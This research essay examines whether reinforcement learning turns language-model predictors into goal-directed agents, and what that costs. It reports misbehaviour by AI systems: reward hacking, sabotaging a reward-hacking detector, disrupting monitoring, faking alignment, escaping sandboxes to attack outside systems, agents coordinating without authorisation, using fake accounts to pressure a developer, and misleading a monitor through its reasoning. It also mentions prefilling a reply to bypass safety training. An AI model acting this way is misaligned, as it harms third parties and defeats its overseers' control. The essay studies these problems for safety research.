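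Another test uses a honeypot, a situation that seems to offer a deceptive AI a safe chance to misbehave. Suppose 1% of deceptive AIs would fall for a particular honeypot. A single deceptive agent is like one draw from that population, so there is a 99% chance that it never falls for the honeypot, however often the testers repeat the test. A predictor of deceptive AIs averages over the population, so it should misbehave in about 1% of samples, and 500 samples would give the testers about a 99% chance of seeing misbehavior at least once. This assumes that RL has left the predictor's outputs varied. Mode collapse, a loss of that variety, could hide the rare response, and Hubinger and colleagues regard it as a sign that trained models differ from ideally conditioned ones.

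The easiest test is to fill the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. A predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad character and continue in the same way, while an agent should behave as well as usual. People already use a related effect to bypass models' safety training. Marks and colleagues note that if someone starts the model's reply with a cheerful agreement to a harmful request, the model tends to carry on and comply. This is moderate evidence that the model is still a predictor.

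A result from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* points weakly the other way. The researchers inserted a wrong action into coding sessions and into a simple navigation game. In about two thirds of cases, the RL-trained model chose a better next action than the original model. It then succeeded in 38.5% of the coding sessions, compared with 22.9% for the original. A predictor might continue a session containing one mistake with more mistakes, and RL seems to have weakened any such tendency. The evidence is weak because competent people also recover from mistakes, and a mistake isn't the same as bad intentions.

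Marks and colleagues also wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict how the coin landed. Heads meant calculating a dice probability, which the model likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. A good predictor should give roughly even odds. Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. The preference appeared in many of the 50 versions they tried, while the base model usually stayed near 50%.

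This is strong evidence that the trained model is no longer a pure predictor, but only weak evidence that it has goals of its own. The Assistant's preferences may affect other text the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Outside a conversation, trained models otherwise behave much like base models. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat format, the model wrote the rest of a computer file in which such a request might appear.

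### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

If RL only selects from what the predictor already contained, the original model should be able to solve the same problems, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

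Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found a valid solution to 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain its success. The base model also assigned high probability to the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning solved problems that its own base model could not, which shows that the test can detect new abilities.

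Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. In 256 attempts at each, it will solve about 99 of them at least once. If RL raises the success rate to 50% on 80 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20, the average rises from 2% to 40%, but the trained model can never solve more than 80. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, average success rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

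Several smaller results support this. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in mathematics from RL on a single problem, which can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports that the original model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained one solved 19, and that the developers cancelled a longer training run as a result.

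But longer training may give a different answer. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers, ignoring their format, rose from 30% to 41%. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), success on programming tasks stayed low for a long time and then jumped, which the researchers interpret as the discovery of new strategies. This pattern alone doesn't show that the strategies were new, because a rare strategy the model already had would also have little visible effect for many rounds before becoming dominant.

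Tasks with many steps provide better evidence for new abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions where the second search depends on what the first one found. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. On mathematics problems without tools, which were not part of the training, both models solved 84 of 100.

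*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* suggests how RL could create a new ability by combining actions the original model could already take. The trained model's individual actions were still plausible under the original model. They were not better on average, and in ordinary situations the trained model chose the better action less than half the time. But its complete successful runs were about 10⁹⁹ (e²²⁸) times as likely under the trained model as under the original. The original would not reproduce one of those runs in any realistic number of attempts, though it might succeed in some other way.

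The starting model still limits what RL can achieve. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models on artificial tasks that combined several simple operations. Some models could do every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and RL did not improve them. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations gave RL something to reinforce, and RL then improved them substantially.

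*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviour more reliable when the model could already reach it, and creation as extending what the model can reach. By this definition, the evidence favours elicitation fairly strongly for short answers and leaves the question open for long tasks. We can infer much less from it about goals. A base model can already portray a schemer, so training that made scheming its normal behaviour would count as elicitation. A model could also learn a new way to search the web, which would count as creation, without acquiring a new goal.

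### What changes inside the model

RL changes a small share of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared ten models and seven training methods, and found that in some cases only 5% of the weights changed. With one method, about 70% of the weights never received an update. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that between 5% and 30% changed.

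This only weakly supports the idea that RL adjusts an existing predictor instead of building something new. In a model with 7 billion weights, 5% is 350 million, which is enough for a router or for redirecting the machinery that models plans. The first of these studies found the same pattern after ordinary supervised training on selected outputs, so it isn't specific to RL.

Interpretability research gives somewhat better evidence. Researchers in this field look for features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Du and colleagues found that RL mostly strengthened features related to formatting, such as the start of a new step. Artificially strengthening the same features in the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Much of the apparent gain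 from this short training run was therefore better formatting.

Marks and colleagues also review studies of character traits. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after narrow training had made the model misbehave in many other situations. The same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The base models already had this direction, and in them it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

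These results favour the persona account fairly strongly, at least for the traits researchers have studied. But training does add some features, which made up under 1% of the total in one study by Minder and colleagues. These new features often concern refusals or questions about the model's own emotions. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from human text may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be finding mainly the evidence that supports the persona account.

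### Hubinger's view and its critics

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were already more worried about RL than about prediction, because prediction is a simpler objective. They argued that a model that understands the world needs little extra machinery to pursue prediction as a goal. "Satisfy human preferences" is much harder to specify, so training for it leaves more room for the model to learn a simpler, wrong goal that produces the same behaviour.

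In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the probabilities of three ways that training could lead to catastrophe. He gave 5–10% to pretraining producing a misaligned model by itself, 10–15% to RL selecting a misaligned persona, and 20–25% to RL on long tasks producing a misaligned agent. In his late-2025 essay, he lowered the first to 1–5% because much larger base models were still predictors. He thought that small amounts of RL elicit a persona the model already has, and that this still largely described current models.

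Hubinger was more worried about training on long tasks. Training an AI to run a company, for example, would be lucrative, and it would reward the AI for acquiring resources and influence. To succeed over months or years, a model has to pursue its goals coherently, so enough of this training would probably produce a real agent. Most such agents would try to keep their goals, and could do so by behaving well during training. Training would then stop correcting their goals, because their behaviour would already earn the reward. Hubinger thought developers had not yet done enough of this kind of training to test his prediction.

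He also expects persona selection to become more dangerous as models improve. A weak model portrays a superintelligent AI badly, so RL selects against that character. A stronger model could portray one well enough to earn high rewards. If that character were misaligned, it would hide its intentions better than the crude villains that today's models sometimes imitate.

In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a critic argued that human text gives models a large and detailed concept of goodness, and that RL's selection for ruthless goals is too weak to overcome it. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but answered that if a task rewards seeking power, every model that scores well on it will have to seek power, including models that started out nice. They disagree mainly about how strongly training on long tasks will push models toward seeking power.

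Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona account predicted behaviour as well at the end of 2025 as at the start, even though developers greatly increased post-training that year. A reader of their paper, *The Persona Selection Model*, asked whether the account would still predict behaviour as well once RL used more computing power than pretraining.

Other critics doubt that the predictor picture was ever accurate enough to rely on. One reader of Hubinger and colleagues suspected that developers use much weaker KL penalties than the Bayesian interpretation requires, so that training acts as if the model had seen each example 50 times. The penalties in recent training runs support that suspicion. Another critic rejected the argument from simplicity. A predictor has to represent exactly how people collected its training data, and he saw no reason why that should be simpler than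 representing how people rated its answers.

The same critic thought that a plan based on conditioning would work only if models behaved almost exactly like predictors and users knew which condition a prompt had set. In practice, people try prompts until the output looks good. They are then selecting outputs by their results, as RL does, and they know no more about which character they have chosen than they would with RL.

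## Do models become less safe when they are trained to act?

Turning a model into an agent can make it less safe, and RL is only one of the causes. Supervised training on records of agents at work can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. RL can reward cheating, which sometimes leads to worse behaviour. A scaffold can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, for example by giving it tools or leaving out instructions about what it may do. Many studies vary more than one of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from RL.

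### Weaker refusals after harmless training

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested supervised training, without any RL, on five models whose developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. They trained all five on records of agents completing harmless coding tasks, and separately trained three of them on harmless web browsing. The table shows the coding results for four of the models before and after this training.

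| | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

The fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 66% of the harmful coding tasks after training, up from 43%. Its success at harmless web tasks rose from 2% to 22%. It completed 62% of harmful web tasks, up from 24%, and refused 8%, down from 32%.

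Part of this increase in harm comes from greater skill. Among the harmful web tasks that it didn't refuse, Llama completed 35% before training and 67% afterwards. If it had kept refusing as often as before, the extra skill would have raised its harmful completions from 24% to about 46%. So skill accounts for roughly 22 of the 38 percentage points and lost refusals for the other 16, assuming that the tasks it used to refuse were of average difficulty. The other two models refused slightly more harmful web tasks after training, yet the share they completed at least doubled, so their whole increase on the web came from completing more of the tasks they didn't refuse. A skilled agent that rarely refuses is dangerous whether or not training made it refuse less, but only a drop in refusals shows that the training undid earlier safety work.

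Hahm and colleagues noticed that nearly all of Llama's refusals began with words like "I can't", and that training on agent records made the model much more likely to start with an action instead. When they put "I can't" at the start of every reply, the trained model refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%. In their remedy, PING, another language model proposes 100 short openings, and a program keeps the one with the best combined record of completing harmless tasks and refusing harmful ones. On average, this raised refusals of harmful requests by about 68 percentage points on the web and 45 in coding, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only 1.8 points. The scaffold adds the opening when somebody uses the model, so anybody who runs the same weights without PING gets the less safe agent.

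These results provide little evidence about whether turning a predictor into an agent gives it bad goals. The models lost a habit of refusing that earlier training had added, and a base model rarely refuses requests anyway.

### How cheating can spread

Supervised training on bad examples can also cause bad behavior outside the trained task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This largely stopped when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a computer-security class.

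RL can have the same effect when the reward is easy to cheat. It is also good at finding cheats, especially on tasks that have no honest solution, where cheating is the only way to earn the reward. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, but it strongly reinforces a lone success, even one that came from tricking the tests. A model that tries such a trick in 1% of its attempts will do so at least once in about 15% of groups of 16.

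In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained model and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early with a signal that every test had passed. They then trained the model with RL on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7 and that the researchers knew were open to these cheats.

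The model learned to cheat on nearly all the coding tasks. Once successful cheats passed 2% of attempts, its scores on all the misalignment tests got worse at about the same time. MacDiarmid et al. saw it pretend to be aligned, cooperate with hackers, disrupt monitoring and frame colleagues. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time. The reward had covered only the coding tasks, so the model had never been rewarded for this other behaviour.

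Ordinary safety training, using RL from human feedback on chat-like prompts, then hid the problem: the model behaved well in conversations but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting all worked. Inoculation prompting added a line to the prompt during RL saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. A probable reason, in line with the persona account, is that cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad character.

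The experiment shows that RL on realistic tasks can cause broad misalignment, but it can't show how often this happens in practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating and used next-word prediction to teach the model the cheats beforehand. RL then made the model use them habitually.

In a later, larger version of this experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) used RL to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. They think a real training run could plausibly look like this at a company that had made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after it had described those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward and tried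 to get around safety monitoring. The starting model never made an unauthorised attack. This comparison is the clearest evidence that RL with bad rewards can make a model dangerous.

The misalignment was narrower than in the earlier experiment. Qi and colleagues' model did harm to get a high score on the current task, but it looked aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or offered no harmful way to score well. The researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward after the task was over. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's goals, but it also makes the misalignment hard to detect, and Qi and colleagues say that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed it.

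Models often reason about their graders even when nobody has deliberately trained them to misbehave. OpenAI's alignment blog defines reward-seeking as imagining the grader and adjusting behaviour to match what the grader seems to reward. It cites several leading models whose training versions reasoned about their graders without being prompted. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect another goal, though the two kinds would look the same in most tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, argues that once models can reason about how people evaluate them, developers can no longer treat reward hacking as a set of separate bugs to fix one at a time.

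### Goals that match the reward only in training

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, if that goal earns as much in training as the intended one. When circumstances change, the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how an agent's training history shapes these goals. Brown and Young trained small neural networks from scratch to find an object in a maze. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Twelve agents trained with a single object, and another 96 with one object and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent into mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings,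 and recorded which one it reached first.

Nothing in the training determined what an agent should do in these mazes, and yet the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

so that an object with a score 2 points higher than another's would win 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the favourite in 90% of the rest.

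Agents' preferences usually depended more on shape than colour, so an agent trained to find a red cross might prefer a black cross to a red ring. Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the new object didn't have the feature the agent already preferred. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the second object's new features. As a result, training on the same two objects in the opposite order could produce an agent with quite different preferences.

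Brown and Young could predict much of this with a small model in which a few values change in whatever direction would earn more reward. A simplified version shows why old goals slow the learning of new ones. Suppose an agent that values an object at v reaches it with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v). The pressure to raise v is σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when v is 0 but only 0.018 when v is 4. If an agent already goes for crosses and gets almost all the available reward, training pushes it to learn that the crosses are red only about one fourteenth as strongly as it would at v = 0. Hubinger's argument about well-behaved models with wrong goals relies on a similar effect.

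This is only suggestive evidence about language models, because the maze agents had no pretraining and their worlds contained only walls and a few coloured shapes. If early values persist in language models too, that could be good when those values come from decent human writing, but bad when they come from badly designed early RL.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether RL makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as money or self-preservation, that help with almost any aim. It compares models trained directly by RL, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback, and reports cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. But training on human feedback usually involves RL too, and finished products also differ in their data, size and safety training, so this comparison can suggest a problem with RL but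 can't isolate RL's effect. That requires comparing the same model before and after RL, as in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

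Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The agents attacked to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most of them understood that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and a few refused to join.

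Agents had worked out the correct answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. This looks like a habit of pleasing graders that continued even when it brought no reward. Reward-seeking doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, since a model that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do that. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised cooperation came from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

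OpenAI also reviewed an RL training run that had contributed to the main model. It found that complicated cheating became more common as the run went on, and that training had reinforced it. Severe cases of unauthorised communication also became more common. This is fairly good evidence that RL strengthened the tendencies behind the attack, but it comes from a single run. OpenAI reported no parallel run without the flawed tasks, so it is unclear how much of the rise those tasks caused.

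Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question either. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training, and they couldn't run the main model. They had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents that they considered unreliable. Their investigation gives good evidence of what the agents under study did and the reasons those agents gave, but almost no evidence about the effect of RL.

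After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during these cybersecurity tasks. Running the same weights with the system prompt and harness of the ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. A dangerous tendency from training may therefore show up in one scaffold and almost vanish in another.

Anthropic described four similar incidents in a September 2026 alignment assessment. In each, a Claude model entered real outside systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The models were told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, and it broke into someone else's systems only after a faulty command kept it from giving up.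 In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model kept describing the internet as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real.

Anthropic first thought the models had simply been mistaken. It later concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and that they had been reckless about possible harm. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything.

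When Anthropic's researchers also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes, Claude Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's system in 69% of replays. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were harmless reading. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have responded to information about permission but rarely checked whether it had permission. Mythos 5 was worse because it stopped only when there was unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet.

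Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2–4% of training episodes, and their rate stayed flat or fell during RL, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that RL steadily rewarded the habit. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This would be a mistaken belief that generalised from training, much as goals can.

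### Using RL to make models safer

Developers also use RL to teach restraint. Anthropic makes ordinary tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. If only one attempt stops honestly, training reinforces it as strongly as it would otherwise have reinforced a successful cheat. OpenAI says it is extending its graders to reward models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

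Anthropic tested this on Mythos 5 by comparing the released model with a version that branched off midway through RL and was trained on more of these alignment tasks. A grading model scored biased reasoning in simulated situations from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average score was 5.2 at the branching point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with more alignment tasks. Biased reasoning therefore fell in both versions, and how far it fell depended on what the RL rewarded. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the test used only 12 situations with five runs each, and Anthropic wrote the situations and supplied the grader.

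Anthropic had early versions of such tasks when it trained Mythos 5. It tried the model with and without them, and dropped them partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them more useful, and the alignment tests of the time showed only a small difference. Anthropic now calls dropping the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Commercial pressure can evidently work against safety even when the developer already has a partial remedy.

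Later models did better. On the same test of biased reasoning, Claude Opus 5's average fell from 4.4 early in RL to 1.7 near the end. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In another set of simulations, Mythos 5 tried to escape its isolated environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic also tested models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. According to Anthropic, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its published report on their abilities and risks, shows that these models still have some biased reasoning, but less than older models.

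All these production models had been through a lot of RL, so RL doesn't inevitably make a model attack outside systems. It is less clear whether the newer models are as safe as their scores suggest. These models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which in these tests it was. The tests may therefore overstate the harm the models would do to real systems. They could also understate it, if the models behave better because they suspect they are being tested.

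In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better, with improved training and awareness of being evaluated as the possible explanations. A fair test would need situations that a model can't tell apart from real use, and these get harder to build as models improve.

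A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat them as having no real consequences. When Anthropic's researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe because the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment would probably have been noticed, and safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), using only the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low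 as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

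## How quickly and cheaply can a predictor be turned into an agent?

Developers can now turn a strong predictor into a capable agent in days or weeks, for a few percent of what the predictor cost. Making one of the best agents takes much more computing power, sometimes more than the predictor needed. More developers can therefore afford to make an agent than can afford to compete with the leading labs.

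### The record since 2020

OpenAI opened GPT-3, then a pure base model, to outside developers in June 2020. Within weeks, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it act by itself, without much success. OpenAI's own conversions took longer. For WebGPT, announced in December 2021, OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser to answer questions. The best version wrote 64 answers for each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. InstructGPT followed in January 2022. It had no tools, but OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, first on human examples and then with RL on human ratings. Later scaffolds depended on this ability.

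| Starting model | Converted model | Time between releases | What the developer added | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | WebGPT | 18 months | A browser, human demonstrations, best-of-64 selection | OpenAI |
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | InstructGPT | 19 months | Human examples, RL on human ratings | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | AutoGPT | 16 days | A scaffold | One developer |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 days | RL on checkable problems, some supervised training | DeepSeek |
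| Kimi K2.5 (early 2026) | Composer 2 | Under 3 months | More next-word training on code, RL on coding tasks | Cursor |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base (April 2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | Supervised training, RL, distillation | DeepSeek |

The gaps between release dates have shrunk, but they are only a rough guide to how long the work took. OpenAI had to develop methods for WebGPT and InstructGPT that anybody can now copy. AutoGPT appeared so quickly partly because GPT-4 already followed instructions. DeepSeek had begun work on R1 before it released V3. The length of the training run is a better guide. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took a little over eight days on 512 chips.

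Cursor's Composer models are better evidence of how quickly an outside company can improve an agent than of how quickly it can create one. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI had published. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a model that had already been through RL and could direct several copies of itself at once, so Cursor did not start from a pure predictor. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued next-word training on mostly code, then ran RL in the same scaffold that its customers use. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor built on the same Kimi weights, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that this successor came out in May 2026 and ranked third on an index of coding agents.

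DeepSeek published V4's predictor and agent together, so the public never had the new predictor without the agent. To make the agent, DeepSeek trained separate expert models in different subjects, using supervised examples and GRPO, and then trained a single model to match the experts' probabilities on its own text. The resulting agent solved 80.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Less than four months later, DeepSeek released an update with the same model structure, which FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* describes as much better at agent tasks.

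### The price of a first conversion

OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

DeepSeek spent the equivalent of $294,000 on the training that turned V3 into R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The base model cost about $6 million, so the conversion added roughly 5%. Before DeepSeek published that figure, the research group Epoch AI estimated the conversion cost at about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining, assuming that the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens during RL. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* repeats that estimate. DeepSeek's figure is more plausible. R1-Zero accounted for most of the spending, and its 5.3 million answers would have had to average nearly 380,000 tokens each to reach 2 trillion, far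 more than the model wrote.

Other developers used a smaller share of their computation for RL. Epoch AI puts the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra at 140,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of what its original base model took. At $2 an hour, that is $280,000, nearly the same as R1's cost, but Nvidia's model started from a much more expensive base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed only 90 steps of RL and about 460 million tokens, less than 0.01% of its pretraining. I estimate this computation costs between $75 and $450, depending on how efficiently the chips run. TinyZero, a January 2025 project from the University of California, Berkeley, spent less than $30 using RL to teach a base model with 3 billion parameters to search for solutions in an arithmetic game.

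Most of these conversions produced systems that reason about mathematics and code. An agent that works for hours with tools needs more training than that. The cheapest conversions also relied on earlier spending by other developers. Before RL, Nvidia trained Nemotron on reasoning generated by R1, and Microsoft trained Phi on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini.

The reported costs also leave out experiments and failed runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If similar shares applied to R1's conversion alone, which nobody has measured, the whole effort would have cost between $1.3 million and $3.1 million. A company following the leaders may need fewer experiments, because it can read publications, hear rumours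 or train on a leader's outputs. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai's share is closer to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

### Why the best agents cost far more

Turning a predictor into an agent is cheap at first because the returns to RL are roughly logarithmic. On the published curves for o1 and R1, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a similar number of benchmark points. If going from $100,000 to $1 million adds ten points, the next ten cost another $9 million and the ten after that another $90 million. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL but working to raise that to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

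RL's share of training compute has therefore risen quickly from a very low level. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute for it. That figure almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, the two are equal after about ten months. Something close to this happened at xAI, whose July 2025 launch presentation for Grok 4 showed RL using about as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek devoted a smaller share to V3.2's post-training, which it reported took more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

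For 2026 models, the highest published shares of compute spent after base training come from Cursor. About a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor, according to Cursor vice president Lee Robinson, quoted in Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. For Composer 2.5, handyai's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%. If the Kimi base cost about as much as DeepSeek-V3, Cursor's part would have cost roughly $18 million for Composer 2 and $34 million for Composer 2.5. Some of that went into more next-word training on code, so RL's share was lower. The leading closed labs have not published comparable figures for their 2026 models.

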